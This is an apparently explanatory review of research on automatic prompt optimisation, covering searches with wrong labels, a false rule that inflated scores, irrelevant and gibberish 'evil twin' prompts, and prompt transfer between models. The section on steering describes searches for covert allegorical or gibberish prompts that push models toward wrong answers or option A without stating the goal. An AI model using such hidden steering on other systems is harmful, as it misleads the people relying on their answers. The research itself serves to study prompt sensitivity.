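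A fresh test set can miss some kinds of overfitting. *TextReg* (2026) describes prompts that grow longer as they accumulate narrow rules drawn from particular examples. Such a prompt may do well on new questions from the same source but fail on harder versions or related tasks.

### Searching with wrong answers

If found prompts score higher because they state the task better, a search given wrong answers to learn from should find worse prompts. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They used the Diamond subset of GPQA and two sets from a collection of especially hard reasoning problems: Web of Lies, which asks which characters in a puzzle are telling the truth, and Multistep Arithmetic, which uses invented operators.

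The search started from a plain sentence such as "Answer the given multiple choice question." In each of ten rounds, the model answered three training questions, and a language model criticised the answers and rewrote the prompt, much as in ProTeGi. Melcer and colleagues ran each condition 30 times without validation, so every rewrite replaced the old prompt. They also ran each condition five times with validation, in which the program wrote three new prompts per round and accepted the best only if it beat the current prompt on 50 separate questions.

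They then repeated the search with wrong labels on the training questions. For GPQA, they labeled the option after the correct one as the answer. For Web of Lies, they substituted a random answer, and for Multistep Arithmetic, they added a random integer between −10 and 10 to the correct answer. The wrong labels caused no significant loss of test accuracy on any dataset.

The unvalidated runs are reasonable evidence of this. If wrong labels had lowered accuracy by 0.8 standard deviations, usually considered a large effect, each comparison would have had a 79% chance of detecting it. The validated runs, with only five per condition, would have had a 12% chance. Neither set of runs could reliably detect a small loss.

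The validated runs also used correct labels to choose between prompts. When Melcer and colleagues made those labels incorrect too, accuracy fell on Multistep Arithmetic, though the drop was barely statistically significant. Correct answers may matter more for choosing a prompt than for writing one.

Melcer and colleagues think the search probably raises scores mainly by improving the answers' general format or adding general advice, and rarely by drawing lessons from a particular question. Such advice includes reasoning in steps, not giving up and answering "unknown", and keeping the answer within the length limit. A proposer can give all of it without knowing the right answers. The instructions for marking the final answer never changed, so that part of the format can't explain the gains.

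Other results fit this explanation. When the proposer saw no training questions and was only asked to improve the prompt, accuracy still rose on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. Rephrasing the prompt without changing its meaning did not help. On Web of Lies, however, leaving out the labels lowered accuracy in the unvalidated runs, while replacing them with wrong ones did not. Perhaps even random "yes" or "no" labels discouraged the model from answering "unknown".

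A longer search did not memorise its examples either. After 100 rounds on the same 30 questions, accuracy on them was about the same as after the first ten. When the questions were given wrong labels, the search never got the model to give the wrong answers.

A proposer can use specific examples under other conditions. In a check by Mitra and Mahmud with GPT-5 as the proposer, accuracy was 95.3% when the proposer saw the test questions and 73.4% when it did not. Wrong labels would probably also do more harm where the correct answer depends on a private rule, such as the bicycle shop's definition of "urgent". None of the three datasets has such a rule.

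### A false rule that raised accuracy

Melcer and colleagues tested the eight sections of one of the best prompts for Web of Lies. They ran each section alone, then removed one section at a time from the full prompt. The third section had a clear effect on accuracy. It contained an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely and a claim that the puzzles always have definite answers.

The claim is false, since a character's honesty is sometimes impossible to determine. But "unknown" is rarely the right answer, and the model gave it too often, so a prompt that nearly bans it raised the score. Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence hacking, because the prompt exploits how common each answer is. The prompt should do worse on puzzles where "unknown" is correct more often.

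The false rule came from a critic, a language model that judged the answers without seeing the correct ones. The target model had answered "unknown" for all three characters in a puzzle. The critic asserted that all three were telling the truth, although one character's honesty could not be determined. Its feedback included the advice never to give up on a definite answer, which was added to the next prompt.

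In searches that used the correct answers, the proposer had to allow for puzzles where "unknown" was right, so it wrote milder advice, such as trying several approaches first. The model often followed this advice only partly and gave up early, and the more accurate instruction scored lower.

In new runs of the same critic-based search, Melcer and colleagues also tested whether validation helped by protecting a good prompt from a bad rewrite or by giving the search more chances to find a good prompt. Testing one rewrite per round was not significantly better than accepting every rewrite, but testing five was. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from the extra chances. Unlike the gain from luck in the 24-candidate example, this gain appeared on separate test questions.

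### What the parts of a prompt contribute

Format was the main source of improvement in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. They ran six search methods three times each on four tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target and only 20 training questions. In 49% of the 72 runs, the model scored lower than it did without a searched prompt. The exception was HelpSteer2, a rating task that required a structured rubric and JSON output. All six methods improved the score there, from 68.0 to as much as 74.8. The model could produce the required format but did not by default. On the other three tasks, which accepted ordinary prose, the best method gained at most 1.1 points.

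When a task requires a rubric that the starting prompt doesn't mention, adding one makes the task description more complete, so fixing the format is hard to separate from stating the task better.

Zhang and colleagues suggest trying 10 to 20 candidates on 20 questions and searching further only if the best gains more than two points. The rule correctly sorted their four tasks, but they had based it on those same tasks. With answers scored right or wrong, luck could easily produce a gain of two points. If ten candidates all had a true accuracy of 60%, the best score among them would be about 17 points too high if their errors were independent, and about five points too high even if question difficulty accounted for 91% of the variance.

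General prompting habits can help on one task and hurt on another. Gong and Wen compared 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from DSPy searches, adjusting for differences between the prompts before each edit. On step-by-step tasks, such as joining the last letters of words, edits that encouraged the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with accuracy changes 6.2 points better than those for other edits. On logic tasks, requests to be brief or simple were associated with changes 8.3 points worse, possibly because they cut the reasoning short.

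On maths, edits that added reminders such as "make sure to" were associated with accuracy changes 10.3 points worse. Most of this difference came from a single dataset, and accuracy started so high that edits could lower it much more than raise it. The search programs also chose their edits partly in response to earlier failures, so these figures show associations rather than the effects of the edits.

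Removing parts of a finished prompt is a more direct test. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) did this with prompts divided into sections for the model's role, the task, the context and the response format. On SQuADv2, a reading test, restoring the original task description lowered the score by 6.4 points and removing the response format lowered it by 2.8, but removing the role raised it by 2.1. On T-Eval, a test of using software tools, the score fell by 8.4 points without the response format, 7.4 without the role and 3.9 with the original task description restored.

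Task-specific content can matter, even if the searches by Melcer and colleagues did not depend on it. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) adds advice about common types of error to the prompt. Shortening the advice on each type to a line or two lowered accuracy by about two points on average, the largest drop from any change tested. Sometimes no single part is responsible for the gain, as *Spurious Prompts* (2026) found when it took apart a winning prompt that did not describe its task.

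## Prompts that work although they do not describe the task

A search can return an irrelevant prompt by luck, as Battle and Gollapudi's searches probably did, so a single example proves little. Other researchers have tested irrelevant prompts on purpose, first writing them by hand and later searching for them.

### Handwritten instructions for the wrong task

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tested entailment by having a model read two passages and answer "yes" if the second follows from the first. They wrote more than 30 templates, in five categories, for the text between the passages. They finished the templates before the main tests so that they could not choose templates based on the results.

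| Category | Example of the text between the passages |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | "If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong." |
| Null | No text |

The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. Webson and Pavlick trained most of them on 4 to 256 labelled examples written in one template, and put 16 examples in GPT-3's prompt. A person needs fewer examples to work out a task when given a clear instruction. If models used instructions the same way, they should have learned faster with the instructive templates.

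The models learned no faster with templates that described the task than with irrelevant ones, regardless of the model or the number of examples. Results for the misleading templates were mixed. ALBERT learned more slowly with moderately misleading ones. T0, a model trained on many tasks phrased as instructions, learned more slowly with extremely misleading ones. GPT-3 did about equally well with every type of template except the null ones.

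The null templates performed much worse than the rest, so the text between the passages affected the models' performance. It is unclear how, but punctuation had a large effect in the irrelevant templates, which suggests that part of the benefit came from marking where one passage ended and the next began.

The meaning of the answer words affected the models' accuracy more than the meaning of the instruction, which had little effect. When Webson and Pavlick used "no" as the label for entailment and "yes" for non-entailment, ALBERT's median accuracy after 32 examples was 22.2 points lower. An irrelevant or misleading template with "yes" and "no" as labels often did better than a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog".

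Labelled examples, however, can show a model the task even when the prompt does not. The tests without examples are therefore stronger evidence, although most models barely beat guessing in them. The exception was T0, whose training had not included entailment. Its most broadly trained version, T0++, scored 78% when the text between the passages asked whether the first was grammatical, the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the passages were grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

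T0++ also scored 72% when its prompt contained a remark about Middle English losing its inflections. But on average it did better with instructive templates than with any other category, and it was the only model in the study to do so.

### What people do with the same prompts

Webson and Pavlick found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72% when prompted with the remark about Middle English. Two years later, they and others tested people in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023). They collected 597 responses from online workers and excluded 93 participants who had answered too quickly. Each participant answered "Yes" or "No" to one test question, with no examples or feedback.

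People scored 79% with the Middle English remark, and four models scored between 67% and 83% on the same questions. The intuition about people was wrong, although the 79% isn't directly comparable with T0++'s earlier 72% because the researchers had picked easy examples. Two related sentences and a choice between "Yes" and "No" seem to suggest entailment to people as well as to models. The participants also had no way to ask what the remark was for.

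People and models differed when the instruction clearly described another task. For these prompts, the researchers chose examples where the stated task and entailment had opposite answers. In one, the passage gives "buck" as the name for a male rabbit and "doe" for a female, and the second sentence gives "buck" for a female. A person asked whether the two share many words should click "Yes" if they follow the instruction, but "No" if they judge entailment instead.

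People generally did the stated task, while the models often judged entailment anyway. When the instruction was to decide whether two sentences had the same meaning, T0++ and GPT-4 gave answers that matched entailment on all five test items, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 did so on three, while none of the people's answers matched entailment. Over all ten misleading instructions, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did, but its behaviour varied a lot between instructions.

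Good performance with an irrelevant remark is weaker evidence that a model ignores its prompt than good performance with a clear instruction to do something else. GPT-4's results suggest that this failure was becoming less common by 2023, but five items per instruction is a small sample, and other default tasks might be easier or harder to override than entailment.

### Unreadable twins of readable prompts

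A prompt can also be hard to read and still produce nearly the same replies as a clear one. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for such prompts directly. They started from an ordinary prompt p₀ and looked for another prompt p that makes the model's replies as similar as possible. Their measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p₀ ‖ p) = average over replies d drawn with p₀ of [ ln P(d | p₀) − ln P(d | p) ]

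Here P(d | p) is the probability that the model gives reply d to prompt p. Suppose the original prompt produces only two replies, each half the time. A candidate that produces them 40% and 60% of the time has a divergence of 0.02, and one that produces them 90% and 10% of the time has 0.51. The divergence is zero only when the replies have the same probabilities under both prompts.

Nobody can list every possible reply, so Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 of the model's replies to the original prompt. Because the first term in the brackets doesn't depend on p, the search only has to find the prompt that makes these 100 replies most probable.

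The search changes one token at a time. For each position in the prompt, it uses gradients to list replacement tokens that should help, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. Computing the gradients requires the model's weights, so this is not a black-box search. It worked best when it started from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt.

One original prompt was "Name two ways to aerate soil." Its twin was "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. GPT-4, which saw only the 100 replies, had guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with a divergence of 19.4. Divergence adds up over a whole reply, so the divergence per token is much smaller. If the replies had 100 tokens each, 3.7 would mean that a typical token was about 4% less probable with the twin than with the original.

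Across 100 prompts given to Vicuna-7B, an open model, the twin was closer to the original than GPT-4's guess in 92. But GPT-4's guess is a weak baseline, since it left out the word "two", which changes almost every reply. The original prompt is readable and has a divergence of zero, so readable prompts that work perfectly always exist. The search misses them because its score, like RLPrompt's, does not measure readability. When Melamed and colleagues added a penalty meant to make the twins more fluent, the penalised version was closer in only 30 of the 100 cases.

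The twins also have more meaning than they appear to. The one about soil keeps "aerate soil" and most of "ways", and it contains "két", which is Hungarian for "two". Another twin, for a prompt about problems that AI could cause, includes "problem", "caused", "use" and "AI", along with Norwegian "vil" (will) and part of the Russian word for "which". Both would look like gibberish to an English speaker, but a model trained on many languages could recover much of the request.

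That would fit a finding by Melamed and colleagues that the strange tokens in the twins affect the replies too. When they replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown token, the replies generally changed more for the twins than for the originals. This surprised them, because they had expected the replies to depend on a few recognisable words, with the strange tokens as filler.

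The effect of word order varied by model. In the Pythia family, shuffling the tokens changed the replies less for twins than for nearly all of the originals, as if the models treated the twins as an unordered set of words. In Mistral-7B, twins were usually more sensitive to order than the originals. Twins can also work on models other than the one used to find them.

### A search that must avoid the task

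Evil twins imitate the effect of a prompt that describes the task. *Spurious Prompts* instead used a black-box search for readable prompts that do not refer to the task at all.

1. A writer model, Qwen3.5-27B, produces 24 candidates of about 45 to 180 words. Its instructions require text on an unrelated subject, often in the style of a ritual or a secret protocol, that still has the target model answer the question and finish with a line in a set format.
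2. A filter rejects any candidate that contains a forbidden word. For maths, the list includes "number", "equation" and "calculate".
3. The target model answers a new batch of training questions with each candidate, plus a sample of questions from earlier rounds. This sample, called the replay buffer, favours prompts that also work on questions from earlier batches.
4. The writer model turns the five best candidates into 24 new ones, which also have to pass the filter. There are three such rounds, for about 96 candidates in all.
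5. The candidates with the highest training scores compete on a validation set, and the researchers test the winner on separate questions.

For the mathematical task, the writer's instructions also banned words such as "correct", "precise" and "verify", because these would amount to advice on doing the task well.

A winning prompt for GSM8K, the grade-school maths test, casts the model as an archivist who "feeds the inquiry into the brazier until only one symbol survives the flames". A prompt for GPQA, the graduate-level science test, is about sorting coloured tiles.

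The researchers tested four models on seven benchmarks covering maths, science, medicine, general knowledge and murder mysteries. They compared the found prompts with seven fixed prompts, including zero-shot chain of thought, which asks for step-by-step reasoning. They also compared them with PromptWizard, a search that is allowed to describe the task. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

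| Model | Chain of thought | Best fixed prompt | PromptWizard | Spurious, one per benchmark | Spurious, one for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.84 | 43.84 | 39.61 | 42.74 | 41.08 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.93 | 37.91 | 34.12 | 37.70 | 34.26 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.35 | 49.40 | 58.13 | 57.77 | 53.61 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.79 | 60.07 | 67.99 | 73.24 | 73.26 |

Judging by the reported percentages, several of the test sets are small, with 90 questions for GPQA, 100 for MATH500 and 50 for the murder mysteries. The standard error of a seven-benchmark average is therefore about 1.4 points for the largest model, and probably similar for the others. The two smallest models did no better with spurious prompts than with the best fixed prompt, and OLMo did about as well with spurious prompts as with PromptWizard. Spurious prompts have a clear lead only on Qwen3.5-27B, where they beat PromptWizard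 by 5 points and chain of thought by 13.

The results also depended on which model wrote the candidate prompts, so not every kind of strange text works well, even after a search. Qwen3.5-27B scored 92.0% on GSM8K with the winning prompts from the usual writer, but 79.3% with those from a much smaller model with 4 billion weights. With chain of thought, it scored 83.1%.

### Replies that may have been too long

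The largest model's baseline scores are suspiciously low. With chain of thought, Qwen3.5-27B scored 41.9% on MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test, and 33.3% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. Its developer, Qwen, reports 86.1% on MMLU-Pro and 85.5% on the Diamond subset of GPQA. Even with the winning spurious prompts, the model scored only 67.1% on MMLU-Pro and 54.4% on GPQA.

Part of the gap comes from the model's settings. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Qwen's figures are for thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Spurious Prompts* limited replies to 256 tokens, or roughly 1,000 characters. Step-by-step reasoning about a graduate-level science question can easily exceed that. When it does, the reply stops before the final answer, and the grading program presumably marks it wrong.

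Under this limit, a prompt that makes the model write less would raise accuracy even if it didn't improve the model's reasoning. The archivist and tile prompts both include instructions to be brief. The archivist prompt also bans several kinds of description, and the tile prompt bans explanation.

The prompt that the search found for Qwen3.5-27B on all seven benchmarks together is more direct, an order to be brief with little story around it. It calls for a filter that "removes all conversational elements, context, and justification" and leaves only the result. Its average score was the same as that of the seven specialised prompts.

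The scores also fit this explanation. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-27B got 83.1% with chain of thought but only 54.1% with Step-Back prompting and 47.3% with Analogical prompting. Step-Back prompting first has the model state a general principle, and Analogical prompting has it recall similar problems, so both leave less room for the answer. A model of this size doesn't normally get half of these questions wrong, and they were easy for the models in Gong and Wen's study.

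The advantage of the spurious prompts disappeared on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions that require little step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B scored 95.7% with them and 95.8% with chain of thought, although scores that high leave little room for a gain. The three smaller models scored 1 to 7 points lower with spurious prompts than with chain of thought.

*Spurious Prompts* rules out prompt length as the explanation for the gains, since PromptWizard's prompts are nearly three times as long as the spurious ones. But the token limit applies to the model's replies, so the spurious prompts could still help by making replies short enough to finish. None of the baselines tests this by simply asking for a short answer. Raising the limit to several thousand tokens would also test it, as would counting the replies that stopped before a final answer.

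One winning prompt is an exception because it doesn't ask for brevity. Qwen3.5-27B's prompt for MATH500, a set of harder maths problems, is about a scribe copying a forbidden text, and it asks for a description of the quill, the ink and the candle's shadow. A model that followed it literally would use much of its output limit on the description. Accuracy was 46% with the spurious prompts and 33% with chain of thought. With 100 questions, a gap of 13 points is a little less than two standard errors, so it could be partly luck. The brief prompt used for all benchmarks scored 51% on the same test.

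### How unrelated the prompts are

Many of the winning prompts describe the form of a multiple-choice test without mentioning the subject of the questions. In the tile prompt, four tiles fall into a tray and "only one fits the empty slot". In another, a bridge toll collector lets through only the traveller with a proper seal. A reader who saw either prompt above a four-option question could easily take it as an allegory for picking the right option.

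A word filter can't catch a prompt that describes the task through allegory, so the researchers also turned each prompt and task description into a vector and compared them. Spurious prompts were about as far from the task descriptions as random text, such as a note on restoring a lighthouse lens. The prompts and tasks therefore have different subjects, but the instruction "choose the one that fits" in a prompt about coloured tiles is still reasonable advice for a chemistry question with four options.

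Some details clearly don't matter. OLMo's prompt for GPQA describes five lenses, of which one is clear, although the questions have four options.

The researchers also tested the parts of the prompt that Qwen3.5-0.8B used for the murder mysteries, which describes a librarian filing one of four catalogue cards. They began with only the line that sets the answer format, which scored close to chance, and added six more parts one at a time. Adding the role, the duty and the tone of voice raised accuracy, two further parts lowered it, and the list of prohibitions, added last, produced the largest gain. They conclude that every part is necessary, but adding parts in only one order can't establish that. Each score also has a standard error of about seven percentage points because the test used only 50 questions.

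### Steering towards particular answers

The same search can look for prompts that produce a particular kind of answer, correct or not. The researchers tried five goals: a wrong answer, option A, an even number, a prime number and a number below ten. They compared each prompt they found with a one-sentence command such as "Always pick the first answer". The table gives the percentage of replies that met the goal for the two larger models.

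| Goal and test | Qwen3.5-27B, command | Qwen3.5-27B, found prompt | OLMo-3-7B, command | OLMo-3-7B, found prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, GPQA | 71.10 | 72.22 | 79.00 | 79.33 |
| Wrong answer, OpenBookQA | 92.00 | 81.00 | 86.60 | 46.40 |
| Option A, GPQA | 92.20 | 99.73 | 71.10 | 69.70 |
| Option A, OpenBookQA | 89.90 | 99.87 | 24.40 | 73.67 |
| Even number, GSM8K | 89.54 | 68.86 | 77.86 | 72.61 |
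| Prime number, GSM8K | 65.66 | 15.37 | 16.91 | 14.78 |
| Number below 10, GSM8K | 78.01 | 18.29 | 40.49 | 35.23 |

The wrong answers on GPQA show very little, because random guessing would produce about as many. Guessing among four options is wrong 75% of the time, with a standard error of about 4.6 points on 90 questions, and the found prompts produced 72% to 81% wrong answers across all four models. Weak models were already wrong on about two-thirds of these questions with prompts meant to help them.

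Even a 72% error rate is low for Qwen3.5-27B. With its best readable prompts, the model got 54% right, which is what it would score if it could answer 39% of the questions and guessed on the rest. If it avoided the right option on that 39% and guessed on the rest, it would be wrong 85% of the time. The prompt therefore seems to have made the model answer badly without making it avoid the right option.

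MMLU-Pro has the same problem. Most of its questions have ten options, so guessing is wrong about 90% of the time, and none of the found prompts went above 87%.

OpenBookQA is a better test because Qwen3.5-27B normally gets only about 4% of it wrong. The found prompts raised that to 81%, though the plain command raised it even more. On OLMo, the found prompts raised the share of wrong answers from about 19% to 46%, compared with 87% for the command.

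The option A results are the most convincing. On OpenBookQA, OLMo picked option A 24% of the time when told to, about as often as if it had ignored the command. With the found prompts, it picked A 74% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B picked A almost every time on all three multiple-choice tests. The comparison slightly favors the found prompts, because they repeat their point over a whole paragraph while the command is a single short sentence. A direct instruction of the same length might close the gap.

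### Numbers without a baseline

The results for numbers are hard to interpret because *Spurious Prompts* does not report how often the models give even, prime or small numbers without steering. Half of all whole numbers are even, but 50% may be too low a baseline for judging the 69% to 75% of answers that were even, because answers to school word problems are often round sums of money or multiples of ten, all of them even.

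The results for primes suggest that the prompts had no effect. With the found prompts, between 14.4% and 15.4% of the four models' answers were prime, although the models' accuracy on GSM8K ranges from under 40% to over 90%. Effective prompts would be unlikely to work equally well on such different models. The share of prime answers without the prompts is probably also close to 15%. Counting the primes, even numbers and small numbers among the correct answers would be a quick check.

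The same count would help with the other two goals. Qwen3.5-27B usually solves these problems, so if steering had no effect, its answers would mostly be the correct ones. It gave even numbers 69% of the time and numbers below ten 18% of the time, which could be the proportions among the test's correct answers. The smaller models gave numbers below ten 28% to 35% of the time. The prompts may have had some effect on them, or their mistakes may tend to be small numbers.

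The researchers write that direct commands are usually weaker than spurious prompts for these three goals, but in their results each type won six of the twelve comparisons. The spurious prompts won only on the two smallest models, and their wins for primes, of about one point, are no larger than chance would produce. On Qwen3.5-27B, the command won every time, by 21 to 60 points. The researchers attribute their weaker results to the difficulty of hinting at complex behaviour without stating it.

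### Whether the effect comes from form or meaning

The steering prompts come close to stating their goals. The prompt for option A says that when someone offers a sequence of options, "the first one is the only presence felt". The prompt for wrong answers says to choose the thread that feels like a mistake in the weave. The prompts read this way because the writer's instructions banned explicit commands but suggested phrases about the initial path being the only path and about treating the most likely answer as a trap.

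A person could follow either prompt, but the prime-number prompt is harder to interpret. It calls for a result that "cannot be arranged in rows or split into smaller pieces", which is a fair description of a prime for someone who already knows the topic. Qwen3.5-27B can give prime answers, and did so 66% of the time when told to, but it apparently didn't work out that this description meant primes. Steering worked only where the text made the goal easy to guess, as one would expect if the effect depended on meaning.

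The researchers also ran the search on GPQA with prompts made mostly of gibberish. Meaningless strings, such as "zq!7-aa m%r'0v", had to make up at least 65% of each prompt, and no more than about 20 ordinary English words could come before the final formatting instruction. The table gives the percentage of replies that met each goal.

| Model | Correct, readable | Correct, gibberish | Option A, readable | Option A, gibberish |
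|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 32.22 | 29.26 | 68.15 | 62.96 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 31.85 | 29.26 | 63.90 | 38.15 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 33.33 | 35.56 | 69.70 | 52.59 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54.44 | 55.19 | 99.73 | 56.67 |

Gibberish prompts did as well as readable ones on accuracy, within the margin of error. They were worse at steering models toward option A on every model, by 43 points on Qwen3.5-27B. Steering a model toward a specific answer therefore seems to require text that conveys the goal, but a general gain in accuracy does not require coherent text.

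Gibberish partly worked for the specific goal. Qwen3.5-27B picked option A 57% of the time, more than twice the rate expected from guessing. But the gibberish prompt printed for this goal includes a plain English phrase that makes "0::" a fixed gate. Programmers often count from zero, so "0" may have hinted at the first option.

The gibberish prompt for accuracy also has some meaning. It contains strings such as "Pick the mark", "No extra text", "One char" and "Do not write more", which again amount to an order to give the answer and stop. On GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B scored 54% with the readable prompts, 51% with the plain order to be brief, and 55% with gibberish. It scored between 33% and 41% with the seven fixed prompts, most of which encourage it to write more. The three better kinds of prompt have almost nothing in common except that they discourage long replies and set a format for the answer.

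If that explains the gain, the model was following a general instruction, buried in a strange text, that happened to suit a test with a tight length limit, rather than responding to meaningless form. The researchers read the gibberish results as proof that structure alone can drive broad changes in behaviour, but they did not test the twenty or so leftover English words without the gibberish. If those words scored 55% alone, the gibberish would have contributed nothing.

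## Whether a prompt found on one model works on another

A search tests its candidate prompts on one model, but people often want to use the winning prompt on another. The provider may have replaced the model since the search, or the user may have searched on a cheaper one. A prompt found on one model, the source, transfers if it keeps its effect on another, the recipient. Studies measure transfer in at least three ways, and a prompt that transfers well by one measure can transfer badly by another.

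### Three measures of transfer

Each measure compares test scores for the same task. The starting prompt is the text the search began with, the found prompt is the one the search selected on the source model, and the recipient's own prompt is the one a separate search selected on the recipient model.

gain = recipient's score with the found prompt − recipient's score with the starting prompt

share kept = recipient's gain / source's gain from the same prompt

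shortfall = recipient's score with its own prompt − recipient's score with the found prompt

Someone deciding whether to replace their current prompt needs to know the gain. The shortfall shows whether a new search on the recipient model would be worth the money. The share kept is mainly of scientific interest, as a rough guide to how much of the prompt's effect depended on the source model.

Suppose the bicycle shop tries three transfers between six models, A to F, and records the percentage of messages that each model labels correctly.

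| Transfer | Source, before and after the search | Recipient, starting prompt | Recipient, found prompt | Recipient, own prompt | Gain | Share kept | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 50, 80 | 60 | 69 | 85 | 9 | 30% | 16 |
| C to D | 70, 74 | 80 | 84 | 85 | 4 | 100% | 1 |
| E to F | 60, 70 | 88 | 87 | 84 | −1 | −10% | −3 |

Which transfer is best depends on the measure. A to B has the largest gain, C to D keeps the largest share, and E to F has the smallest shortfall. The prompt found on E beats the one found on F, but only because the search on F produced a prompt that does worse than F's starting prompt. The shop should keep the starting prompt for F.

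All three measures need to be calculated on questions that weren't used to choose the prompt. Suppose a prompt really adds four points on both models, but luck adds another nine to the source model's score on the questions used in the search. The share of the gain kept would then be 4/13, or 31%, even though the recipient model got all of the real gain.

### Early results

The first results were encouraging, though they came from small or weak models. Some of RLPrompt's gibberish prompts kept much of their effect on other models, which was surprising because a meaningless string seems likely to exploit a quirk of the model it was found on.

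Melamed and colleagues also took 100 evil twins found on Vicuna-7B, tried them on other models, and rated the replies. On every model tested except Claude 3 Haiku, more than half of the twins got the top rating. This result doesn't fit any of the three measures, because the ratings show whether a reply addresses the original request, but not how closely it matches replies to the original prompt.

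Some of the twins kept recognisable words that another multilingual model could process, which could explain why they worked on it. Their success therefore doesn't require both models to respond to the same meaningless strings. Testing whether models do so would require twins with no recognisable words.

Ye and colleagues introduced a search method called PE2 in *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023) and found that the readable instructions it optimised were specific to the model. These studies used different models, tasks and measures, so they don't show that gibberish carries over better than plain English, which would be odd.

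### Searching on a cheap model

Searching on a cheap model and using the winning prompt on an expensive one could save a lot of money. Agrawal and colleagues tried this with GEPA on one pair of models, and *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) later tested it on 11 models. During the search, the cheapest model in each group answered the questions while a stronger model proposed the prompts. A more expensive model then used the winning prompt unchanged.

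The savings were large because answering questions used over 96% of the tokens in a search. On HotpotQA, whose questions each require several documents, a search cost about $565 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and about $11, including the proposer, on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The other three tasks were IFBench, the test of explicit constraints; LiveBench-Math, a set of competition problems; and HoVer, which requires finding the documents needed to check a claim. The table shows how Gemini 3.5 Flash performed with the prompts found on Flash-Lite. The last three columns give its scores in percent, and the scores for the found and own prompts are averages over three searches.

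| Task | Source's gain | Starting prompt | Found prompt | Own prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 14.9 | 49.1 | 59.1 | 58.8 |
| IFBench | 4.9 | 73.1 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| LiveBench-Math | 2.3 | 73.9 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| HoVer | 11.4 | 40.7 | 68.9 | 70.3 |

The shortfall is almost the same on IFBench (1.5 points) and HoVer (1.4 points), but the found prompt raised the HoVer score by 28.2 points and lowered the IFBench score by 3.4. The starting prompt was the best of the three on IFBench, so anyone who looked only at the shortfall would have replaced it with a worse one.

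A length limit may have contributed to that loss. With both optimised prompts, more than a third of Gemini 3.5 Flash's replies on IFBench reached the maximum length, so some were probably incomplete.

On LiveBench-Math the source gained 2.3 points and the recipient gained 7.4, so the share kept is 322%. Because the source's gain is the denominator, the share can be almost any size when that gain is small. A recipient that started with a low score can also gain far more than the source did. The share is therefore informative only when the source's gain is large and the two models start from similar scores.

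Oved and colleagues compared 48 combinations of task, search and recipient model. The prompt found on another model matched or beat the recipient's own prompt in 36 of them. Relative to the own prompt's score, its score was 2.8% higher on average and about 6% lower at worst. It beat the starting prompt in 47 of the 48 combinations, losing only on IFBench with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The average is less certain than it looks because the 48 results are not independent. Half come from searches on one small model, Qwen3-8B, and many share the same comparison score. When Oved and colleagues gave the noisier results less weight, the average fell slightly below zero. Overall, the transferred prompts seem to have done about as well as the recipients' own, using a small fraction of the resources.

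Some recipient models had a lot of room to improve because they scored very low with the starting prompt. An answer on HotpotQA counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tends not to give a bare short answer. It scored 23.4% with the starting prompt and 58.0% with the one found on Flash-Lite. A prompt that explains what kind of answer counts as correct would help any model that doesn't already answer that way.

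Prompts found on another model helped little where the starting prompt was already good enough. On LiveBench-Math, most models gained only a few points from such a prompt, and not much more from a search run on the model itself. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not among the 48 comparisons, dropped from 63.5% to 61.1% on that task with the prompt found on GPT-4.1 nano.

The savings also shrink with use, because the prompts from the cheap searches were often longer, and providers charge for the prompt's tokens on every query. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on HotpotQA, the cheap search saved about $35, but the extra cost of running its longer prompt would cancel that saving after about 50,000 queries.

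### The part played by the proposer

A prompt found on a weak model often beat the one found on the recipient, partly because different models wrote the candidate prompts. A strong model wrote them for the search on the weak model, whereas the recipient wrote them for its own search.

Oved and colleagues separated the two factors on IFBench, with GPT-4.1 nano as the source and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the recipient.

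| Model answering during the search | Proposer | Score on GPT-4.1 nano | Score on Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.2 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.2 | 54.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | not tested | 47.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | not tested | 56.0 |

With Sonnet as the proposer, the search on nano produced a prompt that beat the one from the search on Haiku by 7.5 points. But when the search on Haiku also used Sonnet, its prompt came out 1.4 points ahead. So the apparent advantage of searching on a cheaper model came from the better proposer, at least on this task. The search on nano is still good value, since it cost about $3, compared with about $29 for the search on Haiku with the same proposer.

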